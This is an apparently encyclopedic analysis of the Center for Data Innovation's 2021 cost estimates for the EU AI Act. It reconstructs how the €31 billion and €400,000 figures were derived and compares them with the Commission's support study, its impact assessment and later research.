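# The Center for Data Innovation's 2021 estimate of what the EU AI Act would cost

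## The report and the official figures behind it

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* is a report by Benjamin Mueller that the Center for Data Innovation published on 26 July 2021. It covers the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI, which was then still a draft. Mueller's three headline claims were that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over the following five years, that it would reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent, and that a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) that deployed one "high-risk" AI system would face compliance costs of up to €400,000. The EU defines an SME as a business with fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets. In the press release for the report, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller gave the example of a company that turns over €10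 million a year and would lose about 40 percent of its profits.

The Center is a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), itself a think tank in Washington. Mueller was a senior policy analyst there. According to his ITIF staff profile, *Benjamin Mueller*, he had a doctorate in international relations and had previously been chief of staff at a financial technology company in London. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, called the Center "a high-profile US lobbyist", though they spent most of their paper explaining and criticising the Commission's own cost analysis. Mueller's politics matter less because he took his main inputs from official documents that anyone can check.

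### What the draft Act required

The European Commission, the EU body that proposes laws, published the draft Act in April 2021 as a *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The EU adopted the final law in June 2024, according to a study for the European Parliament. All the cost figures from 2021 concern the draft or the plans that preceded it.

The draft Act sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few practices, including subliminal manipulation and social scoring by public authorities. Most systems carried no new duties apart from some transparency rules, which required that chatbot users know they were talking to a machine and that deepfakes be labelled. Nearly all the disputed costs come from the category in between, high-risk AI systems.

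A system could fall into that category if it was a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covered, or if its use appeared on a list. The list covered particular uses in critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, border control and the administration of justice. The Commission gave document management in the justice system as an example of a low-risk application in a sensitive sector.

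Most of the duties fell on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The system's training data had to be representative, and the system itself had to be traceable, accurate, secure and open to human oversight. The report's introduction on ITIF's website also lists procedural duties. A provider had to build a quality management system (QMS), a documented and audited set of procedures for keeping products up to standard. It had to maintain technical documentation, register the system in an EU database and monitor it after sale. Before any sale, it also had to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system met the law's requirements. Most providers could do this check themselves. An outside body, known in EU law as a notified body, was needed mainly for remote biometric identification and for products whose safety rules already required one. The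 businesses and authorities that used a system, which the draft called "users", had lighter duties.

### Two documents, one label

The Commission had two analyses of what the AI Act would cost. It commissioned the first from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) presented the results in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (hereafter the support study), with a notice that the views were theirs alone. The second is the impact assessment, which the Commission's own staff wrote to accompany the draft Act. The Commission's web page for the support study, *Study supporting the impact assessment of the AI regulation*, lists the impact assessment separately as a related document.

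Mueller attributed his inputs to "the Commission's impact assessment". CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply published two months later, pointed out that the page numbers he cited do not exist in that document and belong to the support study. The error matters because the two documents disagree about the cost of compliance. The Commission's staff took their prices for individual tasks from the support study, but they put compliance at 4–5 percent of a system's development cost, compared with 17 percent in the support study.

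### The price of one system

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, a method that many governments use to price regulation. The analyst breaks each legal duty into tasks, estimates the minutes that each task takes and multiplies by a wage. For the minutes they relied on standard tables from the German government, which grade tasks by complexity. They then scaled up from one system to the economy:

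$$\text{total cost} = \frac{\text{value of the European AI market}}{\text{value of one AI unit}} \times \text{cost per AI unit}$$

The AI unit is the study's reference product, an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The team converted this figure from $200,000, the middle of a range of $100,000 to $300,000 that it found in price guides on company websites. The study uses the unit to measure quantity, so an AI system that costs €340,000 counts as two units, and one that a developer sells to three customers at €50,000 each counts as a little less than one.

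Renda and colleagues regarded the reference product's exact value as secondary because they wanted a percentage of development cost, and they asked industry experts to judge the estimates against the same product. The percentage applies to other systems only if compliance costs scale with the system's price. That seems doubtful for cheap systems, because a developer of a €17,000 tool could hardly get its security tested for a tenth of the usual fee.

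The tasks came from five requirements in an earlier policy document, the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, rather than from the draft Act.

| Requirement | Staff time | Cost at €32 an hour | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 hours | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 37 hours | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | 113 hours | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
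| Human oversight | 27 hours | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 hours | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 hours | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The total is 17.2 percent of the AI unit's value. More than 60 percent of it comes from the extras column, which has the roughest estimates. Documentation takes a twentieth of a data officer's year, and human oversight takes a tenth of a data scientist's year plus €500 of software. Renda and colleagues conceded that human oversight did not fit the standard tables, since nobody knew what kind of oversight the law would accept or how many existing systems fell short of it. Under robustness, they listed penetration testing at €5,000 to €10,000 and about 30 hours of outside security specialists at €200 an hour, but the sum includes only €5,000 of this.

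The unit cost may be too low. The €32 wage is Eurostat's average for the information and communication sector, and most of the experts at one of the study's workshops said that it did not reflect what AI specialists earn. Renda and colleagues kept it, arguing that the companies objecting operated in the richer member states and that an EU-wide estimate needs an EU-wide average. Doubling the wage, and the cost of the extra staff with it, would raise the unit cost to about €53,000, or 31 percent of the AI unit's value, if development costs stayed the same. Those costs might also rise, since they include developers' wages.

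The study also leaves out external legal advice and consultancy. Many companies said they would need such help for every compliance activity, particularly to keep their new data records from breaching EU privacy law. The researchers found hourly fees of €250 to €1,600 but could not yet estimate how many hours a company would buy, so they left this cost at zero.

Renda and colleagues describe the €29,277 as an annual cost, but they multiply it only by the number of units that companies develop in a given year. The total for 2023 therefore includes nothing for a system developed in 2022, although someone would presumably still have to keep its records and oversee it.

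### From one system to the economy

To estimate the size of the market, Renda and colleagues used two commercial forecasts of global AI spending, one by Allied Market Research from 2018 and one by Grand View Research from 2020. They assumed an EU share of 22 percent, based on Europe's share of the AI software market, and filled in the missing years by assuming exponential growth. The older forecast implies EU investment in AI of €31.7 billion in 2025, and the newer one implies €66.3 billion. They thought the higher figure was more likely because other recent forecasts agreed with it and accounted for the shift to digital tools caused by the pandemic.

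A €66.3 billion market would contain about 390,000 AI units, and compliance at €29,277 each would cost €11.4 billion in 2025. With the lower forecast, the total is €5.5 billion. These amounts assume that every AI system in the EU must comply and that no company already does any of the required work. Renda and colleagues then dropped both assumptions, but Mueller's €31 billion is based on their figures from before that change.

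The team first subtracted a business-as-usual factor, the share of the cost that companies would bear even without the law. It estimated this factor without surveying existing practice. It ranked 17 sectors by how intensively they use data, on the theory that data-heavy industries are better prepared, and assumed that the best prepared could avoid at most half of the cost. The IT sector therefore started with a 50 percent discount and transport with less than 6 percent. The team then assumed that the other sectors would catch up, slowly at first and very fast from 2023, when it expected the law to begin to affect companies. The average discount rises from 9 percent in 2020 to 36 percent in 2025, which brings the cost of a unit down to €18,629, or 11 percent of its value. Part of that increase comes from companies learning to comply with the new rules, which is a real saving but not one they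 would have made without the law.

The much larger reduction came from the assumption that only 10 percent of AI systems are high-risk, which divides the total by ten. Renda and colleagues did not derive the 10 percent figure, and they wrote that the true share was unknown and would depend on the legal definition. Under this assumption, the estimated cost of compliance to the EU economy in 2025 is between €347 million and €726 million.

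Conformity assessment came on top. The study puts the price of having a notified body examine a single AI unit at €16,800 where the product already undergoes some other assessment and €23,000 where it does not. With the higher market forecast, and on the assumption that every high-risk unit goes through such an examination, that adds €727 million and brings the total for 2025 to €1.45 billion. (The study prices the alternative route, through a QMS, separately. Mueller's €400,000 for a small company comes from there.)

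### From 17 percent to 4–5 percent

The Commission's staff kept all five prices but counted only three as costs of the law to AI suppliers. They moved human oversight, at €7,764, to the users of AI as an operating cost. They treated robustness and accuracy, at €10,733, as normal practice, arguing that suppliers have to make sure their products work anyway, so only companies below the usual standard would face this cost. Those two items make up 63 percent of the original total. The remaining three come to €10,780, which the staff rounded to €10,000.

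They then cut the remainder by about a third to exclude what companies would spend anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system by 2025. They described this as roughly 4–5 percent of €170,000, although it is closer to 3.5–4 percent.

Reassigning the cost of human oversight to users is reasonable when estimating what an AI supplier pays, but less so when estimating the cost to the whole economy, because the users are also largely European businesses and public bodies. The impact assessment puts the cost to users at €5,000 to €8,000 a year where oversight is appropriate, but according to a note under its summary table, the totals exclude this cost.

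Removing robustness is harder to defend in combination with the discount that follows. In the support study, the 36 percent allowance for existing practice applied to all five requirements together. It came to about €10,650 of the €29,277 total, almost exactly the cost of robustness and accuracy. Removing that item alone uses up the whole allowance, but the staff then took another third off the rest. They could argue that the 36 percent described an average AI system, and that companies building high-risk ones would take more than average care whatever the law required. That is plausible, but the impact assessment includes no measurement of it.

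If the law covered every AI system, compliance would cost about €3 billion in 2025, or 4–5 percent of a €65 billion market (the upper forecast, rounded). The staff estimated that no more than 5 to 15 percent of applications would be high-risk, a range around the support study's 10 percent, so they put the cost of compliance at between €100 million and €500 million.

Commission staff put the cost of verification, the impact assessment's term for proving compliance, at around €100 million, about a seventh of the support study's figure. Most of the gap comes from the draft Act's reliance on self-assessment. Renda and colleagues had assumed that every high-risk unit would go to a notified body, whereas the staff assumed that only about 5 percent of all AI applications would need one, and they counted €3,000 to €7,500 for reviewing each product's documents. They did not count the cost of setting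 up a quality management system because, they said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), most companies that make AI systems already have one.

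## The dispute over the €31 billion total

Mueller's €31 billion almost exactly matches the total of one row in a table from the support study by Renda and colleagues. Mueller wrote on page 7 of his report, in a passage that CEPS quotes, that the law would add 17 percent to the cost of all AI spending and would have cost more than €30 billion by 2025. The table shows what compliance would cost if every AI system had to comply and no company already did any of the work. For the EU, under the higher market forecast, the annual costs from 2021 to 2025 are €2.66, 3.83, 5.51, 7.93 and 11.41 billion, or €31.3 billion in total. The forecast implies €182 billion of EU AI investment over those five years, and 17.2 percent of that is also €31.3 billion.

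This is a reconstruction, although CEPS also concluded that Mueller had "probably" multiplied 17 percent by all AI investment. However, in the press release Mueller put the cost at €10.9 billion per year by 2025, which is 4 or 5 percent below the study's €11.4 billion. He may have used slightly different investment figures. No other row in the study comes close to €31 billion, so the gap does not cast much doubt on this reconstruction.

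The total also counts costs from too early a date. Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would take effect in 2022, but the news site Tech Monitor wrote in July 2021 that this was unlikely before 2023. Leaving out 2021 and 2022 reduces the total to €24.8 billion. This is a minor objection, because the forecast grows by 44 percent a year and a later five-year period would cost more.

### Which systems would have to comply

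The Commission mainly objected that the law's costly duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. An official told Tech Monitor that Mueller had multiplied the percentage by all AI investment instead of by investment in high-risk applications. Mueller replied that the sectors designated "high-risk" account for up to 35 percent of the European economy, measured by gross value added (the value of what a sector produces minus the inputs it buys). According to CEPS, his report lists education, finance and insurance, health, IT, technical and scientific activities, social work and critical infrastructure, which together account for about €3.4 trillion of economic activity. He called the Commission's 10 percent figure arbitrary and said the share would probably rise because regulators could extend the list of high-risk uses.

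Mueller was right that the 10 percent figure lacked support. Renda and colleagues also expected companies to change what they build in response to the law, which makes the share even harder to predict. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for a review of the assumption on the same grounds in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022). Mueller could have chosen a number higher than 35 percent. Renda and colleagues weight each sector by its size and the share of its firms that use AI, and by that measure his seven sectors make up about 40 percent (with water and electricity supply as a proxy for critical infrastructure).

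A sector's share of the economy is a poor guide to how many of its AI systems are high-risk, because the draft Act listed particular uses within each area. In education, as CEPS pointed out, it covered systems that assess students or determine who gets access, so school timetabling software would not count. Counting by sector also leaves out some high-risk systems. Recruitment software is high-risk even when a car factory or a supermarket chain uses it, and neither belongs to any of Mueller's sectors.

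If 35 percent of AI systems had to comply, the study's figures would give a cost of about €11 billion, not €31 billion. The €31 billion total assumes that every AI system in the EU is high-risk, including spam filters and film recommendations. Mueller's reply to the Commission did not defend that assumption, though he told a reporter, in an article that ITIF carried on its site, that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk".

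In December 2021 the Center published a fuller reply, Barczentewicz and Mueller's *More Than Meets The AI*. They argued that the draft defined AI so broadly, including logic-based and statistical methods, that it covered most software. In one of their examples, a school uses a spreadsheet macro to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. The macro would plausibly have been a high-risk AI system under the draft, because it helps determine access to education. Another example, a tool that finds case files for a bank's call-centre staff, is weaker because the tool has no part in deciding who gets credit.

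A broad definition of AI could raise the cost of the law by covering ordinary software, much of which commercial forecasts of AI spending presumably leave out. It would not make the systems in those forecasts any more likely to be high-risk. To estimate the cost of the problem Barczentewicz and Mueller describe, an analyst would need an estimate of how many such tools exist and a separate compliance cost for each, because 17 percent of the price of a spreadsheet macro is almost nothing and the paperwork could cost many times more than the macro. They also argued that any prudent company with a low-risk system would study the law in case the categories widened. That seems right, but studying a law costs much less than the €29,277 per AI unit behind the €31 billion.

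### What companies would do anyway

CEPS also objected that the 17 percent applies only to a company that meets none of the requirements already. The Commission's official, repeating a narrower point from the impact assessment, told Tech Monitor that suppliers have to make their systems robust and accurate anyway. Mueller answered that, if so, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". The official replied that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' good will.

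Mueller's retort works fairly well against the Commission's own calculation, in which the staff removed the whole cost of robustness and accuracy as normal practice. If every supplier already did all of that work, a legal duty to do it would achieve nothing. The retort works less well against the support study, because Renda and colleagues assumed that companies do part of the work and that the law makes them do the rest. Both the costs and the benefits then come from the companies that currently fall short. Barczentewicz and Mueller added, in connection with quality management systems, that this line of argument is about established companies, since a new company has no existing practice to subtract.

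This dispute concerns a fairly small part of the total. Subtracting the business-as-usual factor lowers the total from €31.3 billion to €24.2 billion. If the factor stayed at its initial 9 percent, instead of rising as companies learned the new rules, the total would be about €28.5 billion.

### The totals under other assumptions

The following five-year totals come from the support study's tables. The 35 percent row is the first row scaled down, and the other rows are sums of the yearly values.

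| Systems that must comply | Market forecast | Existing practice subtracted | Cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | High | No | €31.3 billion |
| All | High | Yes | €24.2 billion |
| All | Low | No | €13.6 billion |
| 35 percent | High | No | €11.0 billion |
| 10 percent | High | Yes | €2.4 billion |
| 10 percent, with conformity assessment | High | Yes | €4.4 billion |

Mueller's total is about 13 times the study's own figure for compliance, mainly because of the share of AI treated as high-risk, which alone accounts for a factor of ten.

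The last row shows a cost that Mueller could have included but did not. His 17 percent covers the five requirements but not having a notified body examine a system, which adds €2 billion over five years if 10 percent of systems are high-risk. If 35 percent were high-risk, it would add €7 billion, and the total would be about €18 billion with nothing subtracted. That is probably too high, since the draft Act let most providers assess their own systems, but it is a much better case for the Center than the one Mueller made.

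### Later evidence on the high-risk share

Researchers have since classified real AI systems and mostly found that more than 10 percent were high-risk. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German organisation that helps businesses adopt AI, used the draft texts of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council to classify more than 100 systems for use in companies. It judged 18 percent to be high-risk and 42 percent low-risk, and could not place the other 40 percent, so the true high-risk share in that sample was between 18 and 58 percent.

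In 2026, the appliedAI Institute for Europe published *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a larger study. The team collected 2,451 AI uses from the websites of 628 German start-ups, had five language models vote on each use's risk class, and then had experts check the results. The team could classify 559 of the start-ups, of which 142, or 25.4 percent, had at least one high-risk use. It concluded that the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 percent does not hold for German AI start-ups.

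That comparison is loose because the Commission's range refers to applications, while the 25.4 percent refers to companies. Each start-up had about four uses on average, and the team classified it by its riskiest one. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk use, about 6 percent of all uses would be high-risk. The real share is presumably between that and about a quarter, so it could be within the Commission's range or well above it.

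The classification also depends on who makes it. The language models labelled 197 of the 559 start-ups high-risk, or 35 percent, and the reviewers moved 55 of them to a lower class. The reviewers did not apply the exemptions in Article 6(3) of the final law, under which some systems with a listed use are not classed as high-risk. Their high-risk share is therefore too high for the final law, but this matters little for the comparison with the 2021 estimates, because the draft Act contained no such exemptions. Some of the uncertainty comes from the law itself, as the Commission was still taking comments on its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in July 2026.

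With a share of 25 percent, the five-year total would be about €8 billion, or about €6 billion after subtracting the cost of existing practice. Even at 58 percent, the top of appliedAI's range, it would be €18 billion before the subtraction. The evidence suggests the support study's 10 percent may well have been too low, perhaps by a factor of two, but none of it supports 100 percent.

### Costs that recur, and the size of the market

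The support study may also underestimate the total because it counts each system's yearly cost only once. If every system developed from 2021 onwards stayed in use and incurred the full €29,277 every year, the five-year total, before subtracting existing practice, would be €72 billion with all systems having to comply, €25 billion with 35 percent and €7 billion with 10 percent.

These numbers are upper limits because much of the work, such as learning the requirements or buying test data, happens only once. The clearest recurring cost is the extra staff, which Renda and colleagues put at €12,800 a year. If only that cost recurred, the totals would be about €49 billion, €17 billion and €5 billion. Even these totals may be too high, since market forecasts often count yearly subscriptions for older systems as new spending. If that happened here, the study already includes some of the cost of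 keeping those systems compliant.

Combining the full recurring cost with a 35 percent share and a notified body's examination of every high-risk system gives about €32 billion. This reaches Mueller's total without treating every AI system as high-risk, but only by choosing the most expensive option at each step. Mueller did not make this argument or rely on it for his figure.

Later measurements of the size of the market differ by far more than the two forecasts did. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* puts AI investment in the EU in 2023 at €257 billion, of which €188 billion was private and €69 billion public. The support study's higher forecast for that year was €32 billion. Most of the difference probably comes from different definitions of AI investment. The OECD counts a share of spending on things like computer hardware, software and telecommunications equipment, using AI's share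 of patents as a guide. Applying 17 percent to the OECD total would produce a figure with very little meaning (€44 billion for 2023 alone), because the 17 percent is a share of the cost of developing an AI system, and buying a server doesn't require anyone to write technical documentation.

Narrower measures suggest less investment. McKinsey's *Accelerating Europe's AI adoption* cites a figure from Stanford University's AI Index of $62 billion for AI investment in Europe from 2020 to 2024. That is about €53 billion at the support study's exchange rate, close to the study's lower forecast of €51 billion for the EU and less than half its higher forecast of €126 billion. The AI Index figure mainly reflects money that investors put into AI companies, so it leaves out most of what other businesses spend on their own systems.

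I would not read either number as a correction to the forecasts. Changing the market size changes every row of the table in the same proportion, so it cannot support Mueller's total over the study's.

### The claim about lost investment

Mueller's other main estimate was that the law would reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. Tech Monitor reported this as a fall of "20%, or €10.9bn" over five years, which cannot be right, because 20 percent of the study's five-year investment is about €36 billion. The €10.9 billion is the compliance cost that Mueller's press release gives for 2025 alone.

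One calculation connects the two numbers. Subtracting €10.9 billion from the higher 2025 forecast of €66.3 billion leaves €55.4 billion, and €10.9 billion is 19.7 percent of that. This is a guess at Mueller's method, and he may instead have rounded up the 17 percent. Either way, the "lost investment" would be the compliance cost, and presenting it beside the €31 billion would count the same money twice.

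The press release describes the 20 percent as the "deterrent effect" of compliance costs, which would be a separate loss from businesses canceling projects because the law made them more expensive. Estimating it requires some measure of how strongly businesses react to price. A 17 percent increase in cost would have to reduce the amount of AI they buy by slightly more than 17 percent, and the press release contains no evidence for a reaction of that size. The web introduction to the report, ITIF's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), lists deterred investment in start-ups among the "unquantifiable" costs that the analysis excludes.

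If the Act deterred businesses from building AI systems, the €31 billion total would also shrink, because businesses would not pay to make cancelled systems compliant. If they built 20 percent fewer systems, compliance costs would fall to about €25 billion. Renda and colleagues made the same point about companies that leave the regulated market.

The high-risk share also limits this claim. If 10 percent of AI investment goes into high-risk systems, total AI investment would fall by 10 percent if businesses cancelled all of those systems and moved none of the money to other AI projects. With Mueller's 35 percent, businesses would have to cancel more than half of their high-risk investment to produce the claimed fall. Some deterrence is likely, since several companies told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid regulated systems. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found no sign of deterrence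 in start-up funding: high-risk start-ups had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €5.7 million for low-risk ones. But those data are from July 2024, just before the law entered into force, and a few very large investments dominate the averages.

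## The dispute over the cost to a small company

Mueller's €400,000 figure comes from one expert's estimate for a medical device company. Renda and colleagues twice interviewed Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, because the medical device sector already had an approval procedure like the one they expected for AI. Cobbaert described an SME with 100 employees that launches a single device on the EU market. The team then showed his numbers to experts at a workshop, and six of the 11 who responded considered them the most realistic estimates.

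He priced a procedure called full quality assurance, in which the company sets up a quality management system. A notified body audits the system and reviews the documents for each product.

| Cost | Company without a QMS | Company with a QMS |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the QMS | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Training staff | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Outside audit of the QMS | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
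| Setting up an information security system | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Outside audit of that system | €32,550 | €32,550 |
| Documenting the QMS | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Documenting the product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 |
| Notified body's review of the product | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
| **All one-off costs** | **€193,000–330,050** | **€117,750–174,800** |
| Yearly audit | €9,000 | €9,000 |
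| Yearly upkeep (one full-time employee) | €62,400 | €62,400 |
| **First-year total** | **€264,400–401,450** | **€189,150–246,200** |

The two column headings in the support study's table are swapped, so the table appears to show companies that already have a QMS paying to build one. The correct order is clear from the text. According to the text, a company with a QMS already pays for the yearly upkeep as part of normal business, yet the table includes the full €62,400 for upkeep in such a company's costs. Without that item, its first year would cost €126,750 to €183,800.

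CEPS objected that Mueller's number differed from the study's, and wrote in a footnote that the Center had "probably" added €330,000 and €71,400 to reach it. The objection fails because Renda and colleagues had published the sum themselves, giving a range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system.

The estimate fits medical devices better than most of the AI systems the draft Act covered. A company selling recruitment software would have needed a quality management system, but it could have assessed its own compliance. If it paid for no outside audits or reviews, the first-year total would fall to between €187,300 and €287,300. That range still includes €30,000 for the information security system, which Renda and colleagues added because they expected it to become best practice.

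Mueller called the €400,000 the "total" cost of compliance, but it covers only the QMS and the conformity assessment. The support study separately estimates the cost of meeting the five requirements at €29,277 per AI unit, so a company that had to do all of this would pay about €430,000 in the first year (perhaps slightly less, since both figures include some documentation).

### From 100 employees to 50

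Mueller's report applied the figure to a small business, which it defined as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. A Commission official pointed out to Tech Monitor that the expert had described a company of 100. Renda and colleagues had in fact adjusted the estimate for smaller companies, with a simple formula:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{fixed cost} + \text{variable cost} \times \frac{\text{employees}}{100}$$

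They assumed that, for most set-up and audit costs, half is fixed and half grows with the number of staff, and that yearly costs are entirely fixed. For a company with 50 employees, this gives €216,000 to €319,000 if it has no quality management system (QMS) and €159,000 to €202,000 if it already has one. Mueller's maximum is therefore about a quarter too high for the company he had in mind.

The even split between fixed and variable costs is a guess, but some split is likely, and it makes the burden heavier for the smallest companies. Under the same formula, a company with ten employees would pay €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year, more than 60 percent as much as the company Cobbaert described, which has ten times the staff.

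A larger problem is that Mueller's press release says a "typical" SME that "deploys" a high-risk system would face these costs, but the draft Act required a QMS only from providers, as CEPS noted. A company that bought a finished recruitment tool would not have needed to set up a QMS, and Renda and colleagues expected such buyers to bear the cost only indirectly, through the price. They treated companies that order a custom-made system as co-developers, who would be directly involved in compliance. Many more companies use AI than develop it for sale, so the typical SME with a high-risk system would probably have paid far less than €400,000.

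### The 40 percent of profits

The press release's figure of a 40 percent loss of profit for a company with a turnover of €10 million implies a profit margin of 10 percent, since €400,000 is 40 percent of €1 million. The loss would be 32 percent using the study's maximum cost for a company with 50 employees, and 16 to 20 percent for a company that already had a quality management system (QMS).

A company with 50 employees may have a turnover below €10 million. In *The AI Act*, a paper on compliance costs for SMEs by the consultancy Intellera, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022) modelled an AI provider with 150 employees and revenue of €23.2 million, or about €155,000 per employee. At that rate, a company with 50 employees would have a turnover of €7.7 million, and a cost of €319,000 would be 41 percent of its profit at a 10 percent margin. Mueller's percentage is therefore reasonable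 as a worst case for the first year, although he combined the costs of a larger company with the turnover of a smaller one. On the same assumptions, the cost would exceed the whole profit of a company with ten employees.

The loss is much smaller after the first year. The recurring €71,400 is about 7 percent of a €1 million profit. Over five years, Cobbaert's highest estimates total €687,000, or an average of 14 percent of annual profit. Further products are also cheap compared with the first, because the company already has its QMS. Each one adds €13,000 to €37,500 for documentation and review, plus the cost of meeting the law's other requirements. CEPS made the same point, but the lower cost of further products does not help a start-up with only one product or a company that runs out of money in the first year.

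The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021), a hostile article, reproduced a summary of the report that left out these conditions and applied the 40 percent figure to any European SME that deployed a high-risk system. But an SME can have a turnover of €40 million, and at the same profit margin it would lose 10 percent of one year's profit.

### Who already has a quality management system

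The Commission's main defence was that few companies would pay these amounts. Its official told Tech Monitor that €400,000 was the maximum for a company that had to introduce a QMS from scratch. The official called this a "truly exceptional case", saying that most of the companies concerned already came under product safety law, had a QMS and would have no additional costs.

The last part of this contradicts the Commission's own support study. Renda and colleagues assumed that companies with a QMS would still have to upgrade it and have it audited, so they put the one-off costs at €117,750 or more. Much of that pays for outside audits that many providers could avoid, but upgrading the QMS and documenting the product would still cost something.

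The argument about product safety law is right for some high-risk systems but weak for others. Makers of medical devices and lifts have dealt with safety rules for years. But the draft Act also covered software for hiring, credit scoring and student assessment, and product safety law gives its developers no reason to have a QMS. Even in the medical sector, Renda and colleagues found that many software-only companies were having to certify a QMS for the first time under new EU rules. They also wrote that SMEs are less likely than large companies to have one. Neither the Commission nor Mueller gave a figure for how many providers lacked a QMS, and without that figure nobody can say how exceptional the case was.

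The impact assessment left the cost out for the same reason, but omitting the cost is harder to justify than calling it rare. In the article on ITIF's site, Commission staff said that including it would be "misleading". The draft Act, however, required every provider of a high-risk system to have a QMS. If a tenth of them had none, the average cost per provider would be small, yet the impact assessment could still have given the cost for that tenth.

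The omission matters most for the Commission's figure for a single system. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the impact assessment put the cost of the Act, including verification, at 6–10 percent of the investment in a high-risk system, and the Commission called this a "theoretical maximum". For the €170,000 reference product, that is €10,200 to €17,000. Cobbaert estimates that a company without a QMS would spend at least €80,100 to set one up, more than four times the top of that range.

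Haataja and Bryson examined the costs for individual companies rather than the whole economy. They criticised the Commission for excluding some categories of cost from the impact assessment, and the Center for apparently missing the difference between the two documents.

Mueller replied to the Commission that, if most companies already had a QMS, the law would favour them over new entrants. The support study largely agrees with him. Renda and colleagues wrote that the upfront cost might be too high for SMEs and "could effectively impose an entry barrier to the market". They expected it to deter new entrants more than existing companies, which would have a reason to develop further systems once they had paid for a QMS. They also warned against overstating the effect and thought SMEs would probably survive if the law covered only high-risk systems. As evidence, they cited the cost of complying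 with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which one consultancy put at €33,000 to €49,500 for a company with 100 employees. Cobbaert's estimate is eight times as high, so the comparison gives little reassurance that SMEs would survive.

Mueller also told Tech Monitor that if the Commission believed companies would bear no costs for a quality management system, it should offer to reimburse them. This is a fair challenge to the claim of no additional costs, because if such costs arose only in exceptional cases, refunding them would cost the Commission little. Reimbursement would be awkward as a policy, though, because companies would have an incentive to attribute ordinary quality control costs to the AI Act.

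The Commission's spokesperson answered that its Coordinated Plan on AI already contained support for new companies. Participants in the support study's workshop had proposed a platform through which SMEs could share the cost of a QMS. In *Reflections on the EU's AI Act and How we Could Make it Even Better*, Haataja and Bryson (2022) doubted that occasional consultations with national authorities would help SMEs much, and thought software tools for compliance would help more. Haataja had a commercial interest in this as chief executive of Saidot, which sells such tools.

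### Later estimates

Pellegrino and colleagues estimated the cost to their 150-person company in several ways. They first treated all its revenue as spending on AI systems and applied the support study's unit cost, which gave about €4 million a year, or more than 17 percent of revenue. They considered this unrealistic because much of a software company's revenue pays for services that have little to do with compliance. When they used only the company's research and development budget of about €3.4 million, the estimate fell to €611,000.

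Their preferred method adds up three yearly costs:

- €146,400 for software platforms, of which €25,000 is for managing data, €50,000 for overseeing AI systems and €71,400 for a QMS.
- €138,000 for compliance work, assumed to be 4 percent of the research and development budget.
- €16,800 for conformity assessment.

The total is €301,200 a year, or 1.3 percent of revenue. If EU-funded advice centres (European Digital Innovation Hubs) did part of the work for free, the total would fall to €229,444.

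This estimate is only partly independent of the 2021 figures, because the €71,400 and the €16,800 come from the support study. Most of the €71,400 was an employee's wage rather than a software fee. The 4 percent is the middle of a range of 2 to 6 percent, and varying it across that range changes the total from about €232,000 to about €370,000. The model also leaves out the one-off cost of setting up a QMS. Adding Cobbaert's estimate of that cost would bring the first-year total to between €381,000 and €461,000, which is close to Mueller's figure but for a company with three times as many employees. The recurring cost is more worrying than anything in Mueller's claim, because it is four times the support study's €71,400 and continues after the first year.

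Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, gave a higher range in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Bonefeld-Dahl wrote that a company with 50 workers that makes a high-risk AI tool for machinery, medical devices or radio equipment would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, then up to €150,000 a year. The €320,000 is the support study's €319,000, rounded, which already includes the first year's running costs and applies to a company without a QMS. The article is about manufacturers that already follow strict product safety rules, so the study's €159,000 to €202,000 would often be the better comparison. Bonefeld-Dahl also repeats the claim about 40 percent of profits without giving a source.

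The upper number comes from a 2025 study of AI standards by the German AI Association. Bonefeld-Dahl cites it for three amounts that together make €600,000: €300,000 a year to operate, over €200,000 to get certified and €100,000 for staff. Adding them is questionable, because an annual operating cost isn't an initial cost and might well include staff. Bonefeld-Dahl does not say whether companies had already spent these amounts or only expected to.

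Researchers have also repeated the €400,000 figure without its conditions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives it as the estimated maximum cost of bringing some AI systems into compliance, then presents the 17 percent figure as the same burden "put differently". The two figures measure different things and would match only for a system that cost about €2.4 million to develop.

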